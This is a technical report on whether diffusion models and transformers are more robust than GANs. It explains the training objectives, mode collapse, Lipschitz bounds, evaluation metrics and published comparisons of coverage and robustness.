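# Robustness of diffusion models and transformers compared with GANs under noise, adversarial perturbation and distribution shift

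## What are GANs, diffusion models and transformers, and what does robustness mean for each?

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples and produces new data of the same kind, such as photographs, speech, rainfall maps or measurements of a radio channel. Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, date from 2014 and led image generation for several years. Diffusion models overtook them in quality and variety soon after 2020. Transformers began as networks for machine translation and are now used in several kinds of generator. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when its data are noisy, when someone has tampered with them, or when they come from a different source than the training data. Any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

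This report tests the common claim that diffusion models and transformers are more robust than GANs. Some of the evidence that seems to support it concerns how stably models train and how well they cover their training distribution, rather than how well they cope with data from outside it. Iglesias, Talavera and Díaz-Álvarez (2022), in *A survey on GANs for computer vision*, credited diffusion models with stabler training, more diverse results and freedom from mode collapse, which is a generator's failure to produce some kinds of data present in its training set. Chakraborty, Reddy K S and colleagues (2023) made the same point in *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. *CADMA* (2026) supports the claim about diversity. It measured how well 11 generators covered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and diffusion models averaged 0.708 on its capacity-aware coverage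 score, against 0.527 for GANs. Generators that produce images as discrete tokens, the family that includes many transformers, averaged 0.515.

The literature is less settled on robustness. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, named robustness among the properties that diffusion models might keep by adopting transformers, though their experiments measured image quality on ImageNet. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (September 2026) treated the robustness of diffusion models as a fundamental open question and offered a first minimax, or worst-case error, theory of it. Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, concluded that the large capacity of diffusion models makes them sensitive to shift when they are used to help reconstruct scans. The benchmark included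 no GANs, so it can't show whether diffusion models are more or less robust than GANs.

The answer matters because diffusion models need more computation to run. In *Vision-centric generative AI models*, a survey of image generators and hardware, Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) report that the best GAN for 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet images had 166 million parameters, while the best diffusion model had 3 billion and scored only slightly better. A GAN also produces its output in a single pass through the network, while a diffusion model often needs tens to hundreds. An augmented-reality headset allows less than 20 milliseconds per image and a self-driving car about 150. Of the four model families they compared, only GANs were an option in all seven application areas they considered. An engineer might still have reason to choose a diffusion model for the car, despite the extra computation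 and delay, if it behaved more steadily in fog or in a new city.

### Generative adversarial networks

The original design, from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trains two networks against each other. The generator G takes a vector of random numbers z, called the latent code, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training set. With x for a real image and E for an average, training pursues

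min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Adjusting D to raise this sum pushes its output towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones, while adjusting G to lower the sum pushes D's output on generated images back up. If D gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, the sum is about −0.21. If G improves until D's best output is 0.5 for every image, the sum falls to −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value G can reach against the best possible D, and that G reaches it only when its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the training data.

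The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, training alternates a few updates of D with one of G, and the two can fall out of balance. The 2014 paper notes that when G trains too long without an update to D, many latent codes collapse onto the same output. The theorem also shows only that a perfect GAN reproduces the distribution of its training data, and it doesn't cover any other distribution.

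### Diffusion models

A diffusion model has no opponent. Its training task is to look at an image with noise added and estimate the noise. The version that made the approach competitive came from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. One training step takes a clean image x₀, picks a noise level t at random from 1 to 1,000, draws Gaussian noise ε, and mixes the two. The network returns its estimate ε̂ of the noise, and the loss is the squared error:

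L = E ‖ ε − ε̂(√ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, t) ‖²

ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Under the schedule Ho and colleagues used, the clean image enters the final mixture at about 0.6% of its original strength, so the mixture is effectively pure noise.

Generation reverses the noising process. It starts from pure random noise, and at each step the network estimates the noise in the current image. The procedure subtracts a fraction of that estimate and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. The original version takes 1,000 steps. Up to a scale factor and a sign, the noise estimate is also an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density and points from the current image towards more probable ones.

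Training a diffusion model to remove noise may not prepare it for every kind of noise or for unfamiliar data. In training, the noise is Gaussian, the network receives its strength as an input, and the image beneath it always comes from the training set. Road noise in a recording or a scan of an unfamiliar organ meets none of these conditions.

### Transformers, and why they are a different sort of thing

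Adversarial and denoising losses are training objectives: they state what quantity training should improve. A transformer is an architecture, a way to wire a network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built theirs around an operation called attention. Each position in a sequence, say each word, gives rise to three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares one position's query with the keys of all positions, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. With the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, that is

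softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In a transformer, any two positions can influence each other in one layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and treats each patch like a word. A convolutional network, the older standard for images, looks at small neighbourhoods and needs a stack of layers to connect distant points. The drawback of the transformer's flexibility is that it requires more data. Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025) recount in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* that a convolutional network did better than the vision transformer after pre-training on smaller datasets, and the transformer pulled ahead only with more data.

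The objective and the architecture are separate choices and can be combined freely. Peebles and Xie kept the diffusion objective but replaced the usual convolutional network, a U-Net, with a transformer. Their model, DiT, set a new best score on ImageNet. *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as a dominant family of generators. Iglesias and colleagues describe TransGAN, which uses transformers for both the generator and the discriminator. When people say "transformer" without qualification, they often mean an autoregressive model, which predicts one token (a word fragment, or a code for a piece of an image) from the tokens before it, appends it, and repeats. It is trained to maximise the probability of the actual next token. Emu3, which *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026) lists among recent generators, handles text, images and video this way.

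| Training objective | Convolutional example | Transformer example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | DCGAN | TransGAN, StyleSwin |
| Denoising (diffusion) | The U-Net model of Ho and colleagues | DiT, Stable Diffusion 3 |
| Next-token prediction | PixelCNN++ | DALL·E (2021), Emu3 |

Comparing transformers with GANs means comparing an architecture with a training objective. If a diffusion transformer outperforms a convolutional GAN on shifted data, the reason might be its objective, its architecture, or the larger training set that newer models usually have. An experiment can separate these factors only by varying one and holding the other two fixed.

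### Where trouble can enter

A hospital might use a generative model to turn quick, low-dose CT scans into clean images. This process can fail in different ways at several points.

The training data may be noisy. Some supposedly clean scans show bright streaks from metal fillings, and the model learns the streaks as part of what a jaw looks like.

A small change to the latent code, the random numbers that many generators draw for each output, may have a large effect on the image. Two nearly identical codes should give nearly identical images. If a blood vessel appears in one image but not the other, the fault lies in the mapping from code to image, because the patient's data have not changed. Iglesias and colleagues describe a test for this called perceptual path length, which involves moving through the latent space in small steps and measuring how much the image changes. In a diffusion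 model, the initial noise plays a role similar to that of the latent code.

The conditioning input, which is the data the model must turn into an output, may be noisier than the training data or unfamiliar in some other way. For example, if a technician lowers the dose below any in the training set, a scan of the same patient will be grainier.

In an adversarial perturbation, an attacker uses the model's gradients to choose changes to the scan that are too small to see but make a tumour vanish from the output. Random noise almost never points in the most harmful direction, whereas the attacker searches for it. A model may therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a tiny adversarial perturbation.

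Finally, the hospital begins scanning children after training its model on adults. The patient population has shifted, even if every scan is of perfect quality.

Denker and colleagues write a measurement as y = Ax + η, where x is the true image, A the physics of the scanner and η the noise. A lower dose changes η, imaging children changes x, and a slightly miscalibrated scanner changes A. An adversarial attack adds a perturbation to y that depends on the model. Good results under one of these changes may not carry over to another, so the most important part of a robustness claim is which change it covers.

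### What "generalises better" means depends on the job

In unconditional generation, the model turns random numbers into outputs such as faces. Users supply no input that could be unfamiliar, so distribution shift here concerns whether the outputs match the real distribution, including real examples absent from the training set. The model itself can introduce a shift. *Investigating Shifts in GAN Output-Distributions* (2021) found that GANs learn a version of the true distribution shifted enough that simple binary classifiers could easily tell generated images from real ones. A model that generalises better omits fewer kinds of face and does not merely reproduce its training images.

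A conditional model generates its output from an input, such as a noisy recording to clean up or a coarse climate map to sharpen. There is usually a correct answer to compare the output with, and generalising means staying close to that answer when the input is unusual. Many detailed maps are possible for one coarse map, so a good model's samples should differ about as much as the truth is uncertain. Too little variation among the samples for a single input is called under-dispersion, and it makes the model overconfident. This can happen even when the model's outputs vary widely from one input to another.

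A less familiar use of a generator is as a prior, which is what a model assumes about plausible signals before it sees a measurement. The developer trains the generator on clean images alone, without reference to any scanner. When a measurement arrives, an algorithm looks for an image that both fits the measurement and is likely under the generator. With a GAN, this can mean searching for the latent code whose output agrees with the data. With a diffusion model, the algorithm typically adjusts the denoising steps to bring the image closer to the measurement. A new scanner needs no new training, since A is used only during reconstruction. However, a strong prior may fill gaps with whatever the training set contained. In tests by Denker and colleagues on scans of walnuts taken from few angles, some diffusion reconstructions agreed with the measurement but contained invented structure. Realistic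 content that the input does not support is called a hallucination. A prior generalises well if the measurement overrides it when the two conflict, which is nearly the opposite of reproducing the training distribution faithfully.

Last, a generator can supply training data for another model, often a classifier. Robustness here means the classifier's robustness, and odd-looking images may still train it well. Iglesias and colleagues mention GAN images of diseased plants and of medical scans, two areas where real pictures are scarce. Diffusion images are used the same way. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) covers a method that used them to improve ImageNet classifiers by up to 1.5%, though the survey also concludes that data augmentation in general helps more against small shifts than large ones. Chakraborty and colleagues describe work in which GANs were deliberately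 used to make out-of-distribution samples, data from outside the training distribution that would count as failures in unconditional generation, so that a classifier could better estimate its own uncertainty.

### The scores

Four measures recur in this literature, and they answer different questions.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A standard image classifier, Inception v3, converts each picture into a list of features. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features of the real images, and μ′ and Σ′ those of the generated ones, then

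FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

A lower FID is better. The score reflects both the variety and the realism of a set of generated images, but it can't show whether a particular scan is correct. It also depends on which real images are used for comparison. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using the training images for comparison, as was standard. The same model scored 5.24 against the held-out test images. A good FID measured against training images is therefore evidence that the generated images are close to the training data, but it provides little information about how the model performs under distribution shift.

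PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures in decibels how closely a reconstruction matches the true image. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and one of 0.001 gives 30 dB. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 dB means about half the squared error. When the data leave a detail open, a blurred reconstruction gets a higher PSNR than a sharp one with the detail in the wrong place, so PSNR favours cautious methods. In line with this, Denker and colleagues found that diffusion methods did better on perceptual quality and more conservative methods did better on PSNR.

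The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a set of samples with the observed value. It is the average distance from the samples to that value, minus half the average distance between the samples themselves, and lower is better. If 10 millimetres of rain fell, a model that predicts 8 every time scores 2. A model whose samples are split equally between 8 and 12 is also off by 2 each time, but it scores 2 − 1 = 1 because its spread reflected the uncertainty. CRPS therefore penalizes models whose samples vary too little.

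A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a fixed limit. If it classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 560 after, its robust accuracy is 56%. A weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

### The better score and the smaller drop

With any of these measures there are two ways to say that a model is robust. It may have the better score on shifted data, or it may lose less on the way from familiar data to shifted data. These can point in opposite directions. Here are two invented models that reconstruct scans:

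| | Familiar data | Shifted data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 dB | 30 dB | 6 dB |
| Model B | 25 dB | 24 dB | 1 dB |

On the shifted scans, Model A is 6 dB better than Model B, which means it has about a quarter of B's squared error. A radiologist reading those scans should therefore prefer A, even though its performance drops six times as much as B's under the shift. The size of the drop is more useful to someone who wants to know why models fail, or who expects the shift to get worse and worries about how far A will decline.

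Even the size of the drop depends on the scale. If we convert back to mean squared error, A's error rises from 0.00025 to 0.00100 and B's from 0.00316 to 0.00398, so B's error rises slightly more than A's.

A method unaffected by distribution shift can still perform worse than one that is affected. Denker and colleagues tested several methods, including total variation, a classical technique that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. It learns nothing from data, so its drop from a mismatch between training and test images is zero by construction. On walnut scans taken from 16 angles, it reached 23.2 dB. DiffPIR, a diffusion method trained on matching data, reached 27.7 dB, so it could lose 4 dB to a shift and still score higher than total variation.

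## Why do GANs lose variety, and why can small input changes alter their output?

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN with a perfect discriminator can reproduce its training distribution. In practice, GANs often leave out part of it because the adversarial loss does not directly penalize omissions. The generator also turns a latent code into an image in a single pass, so it can produce clearly separate kinds of output only if small changes in the code can cause large changes in the image.

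### How adversarial training drops modes

*Generative Models* illustrates mode collapse with a generator that is trained on equal numbers of all ten handwritten digits but makes only convincing 8s. The discriminator judges one image at a time, and each 8 looks real, so no single image shows that the other nine digits are missing. The generator's part of the loss, E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], is an average over generated images only, so a missing 3 adds nothing to it. Real 3s appear only in the discriminator's part of the loss, so they affect the generator only by changing the discriminator. A diffusion model's loss is an average over the training images, so every 3 contributes to it directly.

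A perfect discriminator would still detect a generator that produces only 8s, because 8s would be far too common among the generated images. Its best output for an image x is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated images. Eights make up a tenth of the real images and all of the generated ones, so each 8 should score about 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, and every other digit should score 1. A finite network may be far from this optimum after a few updates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this weakness in its definition of mode collapse, in which the generator has to fool only a weak discriminator. If no function the discriminator can compute detects the missing digits, the loss doesn't reflect their absence.

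Even if the discriminator detects the excess of 8s, variety may not return. Once its score for 8s falls, the generator's gradient points towards whatever then scores higher, perhaps 3s. The same discriminator scores the images from all the latent codes, so they may all shift to 3s together. The score for 3s then falls, and the generator shifts again. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018) saw this kind of behaviour in real training runs in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*. The dominant class changed widely during training in some of their GANs, although the same classes dominated throughout in BEGAN.

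Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trace mode collapse to the discriminator's decision boundary. Under the classic loss, the discriminator only has to separate real from generated images. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can lower its loss by moving every image just past that boundary, and has no need to spread them over the real data on the other side. They cite earlier theory showing that the classic loss has exponentially many such dead ends, where small changes to the generator bring no improvement.

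Variety can also disappear within a mode. A generator might produce all ten digits but draw every 8 with the same slant, because many latent codes lead to nearly the same image. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) points out that such a generator can look successful on a test that only checks which modes appear.

### Why separate clusters need a steep generator

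A better loss wouldn't remove every obstacle. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) studies generators that turn Gaussian random numbers, called a latent code, into data in one pass through a network. Its result depends on the generator's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the generator can stretch the distance between two latent codes. If L is 20, moving the code by 0.1 changes the output by at most 2.

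Take any set A of possible outputs, and let p be the share of the generator's outputs that land in it. Let A_r be the same set enlarged to include everything within a distance r. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the theorem is

share of outputs in A_r ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/L)

The latent codes whose outputs fall in A form a region B, which has probability p. Moving a code in B by at most r/L moves its output by at most r, so the output stays inside A_r. The share of outputs in A_r is therefore at least the probability that a latent code lies within r/L of B.

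The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least probability B could gain by growing. Among all regions with probability p, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least. Its boundary is at Φ⁻¹(p), and growth moves the boundary out by r/L, which gives the right-hand side of the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so a longer latent code doesn't help by itself.

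Suppose the real data form two equally common clusters with an empty gap of 8 between them, and the latent code is a single standard normal number. A generator with L = 20 needs a stretch of latent codes at least 8/20 = 0.4 long to cross the gap. To give the clusters equal shares, it must center this stretch on zero, from −0.2 to 0.2, where normal random numbers are most common. About 16% of codes fall there, and their outputs land in the gap. The theorem shows that no arrangement with equal shares can put fewer outputs there.

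| Lipschitz constant | Latent step that can cross the gap | Outputs in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 3% |
| 3,200 | 0.0025 | 0.1% |

A steeper generator produces fewer impossible outputs but is more sensitive to small changes in its input. With L = 100, a latent step of 0.08 can move an output from one cluster to the other, although typical latent codes are about 1 apart.

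The generator can also produce fewer impossible outputs without a steeper slope, by moving the crossing away from the middle. With L still at 20 and the crossing at codes between 1.8 and 2.2, only about 2% of outputs fall in the gap, but the second cluster's share drops from 42% to 1.4%. If the crossing moves further out, the gap outputs and the need for a steep slope disappear, but so does the second cluster, and the generator misses half the data. An adversarial loss that penalises unrealistic images but barely penalises missing ones favours this solution.

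Real clusters usually have soft edges. Salmona and colleagues showed that to match two equally common bell curves exactly, a generator needs a Lipschitz constant L ≥ σ exp(m²/8σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of each curve and m is the distance between their centres. When σ is 1, the minimum is about 3,000 for a distance of 8 and about 5 × 10²¹ for a distance of 20. No trained network will get near the second figure, so the generator has to miss part of the distribution or produce samples in the gap between the curves.

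Salmona and colleagues then trained three models on 50,000 numbers drawn from two such bell curves. The variational autoencoder, a one-pass generator that learns by compressing and reconstructing its data, put many outputs between the clusters. The GAN, whose generator had the same architecture, put few there but missed parts of the clusters. The diffusion model had neither problem. It applies its network many times, so the whole chain can be steep even if each pass is much less so.

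They also tried to make the GAN less steep with spectral normalisation, a common stabilising technique. This held the generator's Lipschitz constant below 1, and the GAN concentrated on one cluster. As they raised the target for the constant to 5, 15 and 25, the GAN began to produce both clusters but also became more prone to collapse. Techniques that stabilise GAN training can therefore reduce variety.

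In a test on noisy copies of two images, a 3 and a 7, the GAN and the autoencoder both failed to reproduce the data. The diffusion model kept the digits apart but generated them in the wrong proportions, a known weakness of such models. All three did better on ordinary handwritten 3s and 7s, perhaps because those clusters lie closer together. It is less clear how far the theorem constrains GANs on photographs, because, as Salmona and colleagues note, nobody knows whether natural images form well-separated clusters. They add that the success of GANs on faces may mean that faces do not form such clusters.

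### Missing classes and drifting outputs

Santurkar and colleagues measured mode collapse in realistic images without asking people to label thousands of generated images. They trained GANs, without labels, on datasets with equal numbers of images in each class. They then trained a classifier on the same real images and used it to label the GANs' output. A GAN that had learned the distribution would produce the classes in equal numbers.

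None of the five GANs tested on CelebA faces and LSUN scenes produced a balanced mix of classes. The imbalance was worse in tests with finer categories. On LSUN, a three-class test gave fairly balanced results, but some classes were nearly absent in a five-class test. The ranking of the GANs also depended on the dataset. WGAN did comparatively well on LSUN but collapsed noticeably on CelebA, and DCGAN did the reverse, so a GAN's coverage of one dataset is weak evidence about its coverage of another.

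Santurkar and colleagues found a loss of variety even where the data had no separate clusters. They trained a basic GAN on a single Gaussian cloud in 75 dimensions with equal spread in every direction, but the generated cloud was much thinner in some directions than in others. The Lipschitz theorem can't explain this, since a Gaussian latent code already has the right shape and the generator would only need to copy it. Santurkar and colleagues call the effect boundary distortion because it removes examples at the edges of the distribution. It also harms classifiers trained on GAN images.

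*Investigating Shifts in GAN Output-Distributions* made small errors visible by compounding them. It trained a GAN on real images, then trained a new GAN on the first one's output, and continued this way for six rounds in all. FID worsened almost steadily over the rounds for four types of GAN and several datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, only about half the classes remained by the last round. Continued training on real images for the same total time caused no such decline, so the repeated copying was responsible.

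After the first round, simple classifiers could tell real images from generated ones using only each image's colour histogram, which contains no information about shapes. They were right 71% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study included no diffusion model, so it doesn't show whether one would have drifted more slowly.

### Brain scans and a weak baseline

Khader, Müller-Franzes and colleagues (2023) compared a diffusion model directly with a GAN in *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation*. They trained the diffusion model on 998 brain MRI scans, each reduced to 64 × 64 × 64 points. Their GAN was a WGAN-GP, a 2017 design that replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score and penalises its gradients to keep training stable. They generated 1,000 pairs of scans from each model and computed the average similarity within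 a pair using MS-SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images.

The GAN scored 0.9996, so its scans were almost identical to each other. The diffusion model scored 0.8557 and the real scans 0.8095. The GAN clearly collapsed and the diffusion model did not, but this is weak evidence about GANs in general because researchers already knew that this particular GAN collapsed on this task.

Khader and colleagues took the comparison from *Generation of 3D Brain MRI Using Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kwon, Han and Kim, 2019), which used training scans from the same Alzheimer's research project. Kwon and colleagues had included WGAN-GP to show the collapse that their own GAN was meant to prevent. Their design added an encoder that turns real scans into latent codes, and it directly penalised the generator for failing to reconstruct each scan from its code. *Modelling the Distribution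 of 3D Brain MRI using a 2D Slice VAE* (2020) later tested both kinds of GAN on a different set of brain scans.

| Average similarity between scans (MS-SSIM) | Khader and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues | *2D Slice VAE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 0.8095 | 0.846 | 0.8786 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.9996 | 0.996 | 0.9995 |
| Auto-encoding GAN | – | 0.829 | 0.8994 |
| Diffusion model | 0.8557 | – | – |

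WGAN-GP collapsed in all three studies, but the auto-encoding GAN came close to the variety of real scans in both studies that included it. Its scores differed from the real scans' scores by 0.017 and 0.021, compared with 0.046 for the diffusion model. The real scans' scores vary between studies, so these gaps can't be used to rank the auto-encoding GAN against the diffusion model, but they do show that a fair test in 2023 would have used a stronger GAN.

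The successful GAN also performed worse when its latent code or resolution changed. When Kwon and colleagues cut its latent code from 1,000 numbers to 100, the similarity between its images rose from 0.829 to 0.927. In the 2020 study, at twice the resolution in each direction, the auto-encoding GAN scored 0.9736 against 0.7966 for real scans, a large loss of variety. At four times the resolution it scored 0.7106, close to the real scans' 0.7019, but it no longer produced realistic brains. Unrealistic images can be as varied as real scans, so MS-SSIM is informative only for images that pass a separate test of realism. Khader and colleagues ran such a test on their diffusion model, and a radiologist rated all 50 of its brain scans as realistic overall, with at most minor flaws.

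### Small steps in the latent code

The Lipschitz theorem predicts steep generators when modes are far apart. *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (Badger, 2023) looked for steepness directly in small networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The test moves an input slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest and measures how far the output moves per unit of input change. It then divides this by the same measurement for a random direction. If the ratio keeps growing as the steps shrink, the network behaves as though its output jumps at that input.

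The ratio grew sharply in both the generator and the discriminator of the trained GAN, but barely grew in the diffusion network. It also grew little in an untrained generator, so Badger attributes the effect to adversarial training rather than to the generator's architecture.

Badger's comparison is uneven because the GAN's generator produced a finished image, whereas the diffusion network performed only one of its many denoising steps. Salmona and colleagues suspect that the full chain of steps has a far larger Lipschitz constant than the network itself. Badger's result is therefore good evidence that small input changes have little effect on one denoising step, but weaker evidence that small changes to the initial noise have little effect on the final image. The report also has a single author, uses one dataset and tests no convolutional or transformer generators.

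The evidence on larger GANs is mixed. StyleGAN, a widely used family, converts the latent code into a second vector, called the style code, and decodes that into an image. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, 2026) describes the decoder as highly sensitive to small variations in the style code, so that small errors in the code cause visible flaws. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) presents example images from GAT, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, that change smoothly as the latent code changes, but it does not measure a Lipschitz constant. GAT also receives a class label, which can switch the output from a dog to a boat, so the latent code does not have to produce that change.

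These results concern the latent code. For a GAN that cleans up CT scans, the important input is the conditioning image, which is the scan. The Lipschitz theorem does not limit how much the output can change when the scan changes, and Badger's generator had no conditioning image to perturb. A conditional GAN could be very sensitive to its latent code but change its output little when the scan is grainier, or the reverse, so experimenters have to alter the scan to measure its effect.

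The theorem can still apply to the outputs for one fixed input. If a blurry scan is compatible with two quite different clean images, a generator that produces both has the same gap to cross as before. It can avoid the gap by always producing the same image, which results in under-dispersion, a problem that also appears in GAN-generated climate ensembles. If the scan leaves little doubt about the correct image, the plausible outputs form one cluster and there is no gap to cross.

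### Mode coverage of recent GANs

Huang and colleagues set out to repair the loss itself. They adopted a relativistic loss, an idea from 2018 in which the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one. With f for a fixed increasing function, the generator and discriminator compete over

E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))]

This loss keeps a decision boundary near every real image, so the generator can't succeed by crossing the boundary in just one place. Theory shows that the loss has no local minima that correspond to missing modes, but gradient descent can still fail to converge. Huang and colleagues therefore added penalties on the discriminator's gradient at both real and generated images.

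They tested the change on Stacked MNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits in 1,000 possible ways. A small network with the classic loss and both penalties produced 693 of these combinations. Switching the same network to the relativistic loss, with both penalties still in place, raised this to all 1,000. With only the penalty at real images, training broke down under either loss.

The full model, R3GAN, combines this loss with a modern convolutional network. It also produced all 1,000 combinations, in nearly equal numbers. Its KL divergence from an even distribution was 0.029, where 0 means every combination is equally common. StyleGAN2 produced 940 combinations with a divergence of 0.42. DDGAN, a hybrid of diffusion and GAN training, produced all 1,000 with a divergence of 0.071.

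Full coverage of Stacked MNIST is a modest achievement, since *AdaGAN* (2017) reported that simple GANs could already generate all 1,000 numbers. Its experiments failed to reproduce the missing modes that others had described. *PacGAN* (2017) reached all 1,000 in every trial by having the discriminator judge several images together, which makes near-duplicates easier to detect. Huang and colleagues, however, list PacGAN at 992. Results on this test evidently depend on the set-up, so comparisons within one set-up, such as 693 against 1,000, are more reliable than comparisons across papers.

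For photographs, researchers usually report recall, the share of real images that lie close to at least one generated image in the feature space of a pretrained network. Huang et al. and Esmaeilzadeh et al. both report a recall of 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, so their figures for that dataset appear roughly comparable. Hyun et al. report GAT's recall.

| Dataset | Earlier GAN | Recent GAN | Diffusion or related model |
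|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL: 0.47 | R3GAN: 0.57 | DDPM: 0.57; EDM: 0.62 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | BigGAN-deep: 0.48 | R3GAN: 0.59 | Many diffusion models: about 0.63 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels, one pass | StyleGAN-XL: 0.530 | GAT: 0.572 | MeanFlow: 0.525 |

DDPM is a 2020 diffusion model by Ho and colleagues, EDM is a stronger one from 2022, and MeanFlow is a related model that generates an image in one pass. Recent GANs have closed much of the gap with diffusion models. On the two smaller image sizes, they match DDPM but remain slightly behind the better diffusion models. At 256 × 256 pixels, GAT outperforms only other one-pass models.

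Recall tends to overstate coverage, because one generated image can lie close to many real ones and count as covering them all. *CADMA* fixes this by matching each generated image with at most one real image. In its tests with a known correct answer, which replaced samples from some modes with duplicates or outliers, standard recall was wrong by 0.213 on average and the *CADMA* score by 0.027. Recall's average error is much larger than the 0.04 difference between R3GAN and diffusion models on ImageNet, so recall can't show which of them covers more.

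FID is even less suited to measuring variety. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID than EDM, 1.86 against 1.96, even though its recall is 0.15 lower. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reports an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet for its GAN, CAT. That is better than every other one-pass model in the paper's comparison, and better than DiT, which scored 2.27 with 250 steps. CAT shows that GANs can still compete on image quality, but the paper reports no recall for it, so its coverage is unknown.

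The CIFAR-10 results also help to separate the effect of the adversarial loss from that of generating in one pass. One version of the consistency model, a relative of diffusion models designed to generate in one pass, had a recall of only 0.419, lower than StyleGAN-XL's. Other one-pass relatives of diffusion reached about 0.59. The one-pass generator that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues built had the highest recall in the comparison, 0.773. Its training finds the generated image nearest to each training image and pulls it closer, so every training image directly affects the loss. The score may overstate how well this method covers the data, because recall was measured against the same images used for training. Even so, a one-pass generator can cover CIFAR-10 well, which suggests that the adversarial loss accounts for more of the missing variety there than the single pass does.

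## Why might diffusion training help under noise and distribution shift?

A diffusion model's loss includes every training image, at noise levels from almost none to almost total, which is a fairly strong reason to expect good coverage of the training distribution. The reasons to expect robustness to distribution shift are weaker, because part of the argument is about how noise affects any two distributions, with or without a diffusion model.

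### From removing noise to the score

Ho and colleagues define noising as a chain of 1,000 small steps. Step t shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · noise

where βₜ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. Adding independent Gaussians gives another Gaussian, so the first t steps amount to one mixture, xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, with ᾱₜ the product of the factors 1 − β up to step t. Training can therefore jump straight to any noise level.

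Generation runs the chain backwards, and the network supplies the mean of each backward step. A standard upper bound on the negative log-likelihood splits into terms for the individual steps. Nearly all of them compare two Gaussians: the backward step that would be right if one knew the clean image, and the step the model takes. Apart from a constant, the comparison is the squared distance between the two means, divided by twice the step's variance σₜ². Substituting the formula for xₜ leaves only the error in the noise estimate ε̂:

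E[ βₜ² / (2σₜ²(1 − βₜ)(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖² ]

Ho and colleagues got their best images by dropping the fraction that multiplies the squared error in the training loss. The fraction gives extra weight to nearly clean images, where the task is easy. Without it, training concentrates on noisier images, and FID on CIFAR-10 improved from 13.51 to 3.17.

The link to the score takes two more steps. For a single clean image x₀, the noised version is Gaussian around √ᾱₜ x₀, and the gradient of its log density is −ε/√(1 − ᾱₜ). But many clean images could have led to the same xₜ. The score of the whole noised distribution is the average of that gradient over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given xₜ. A network that minimises squared error also outputs an average, the mean noise given xₜ. So for an ideal network

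score(xₜ) = −ε̂(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

*Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) states the same fact in terms of losses, showing that the denoising loss equals the squared error in the score, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the network. This is convenient because nobody knows the true score, but the denoising loss can be computed from the noise added during training, which is known exactly.

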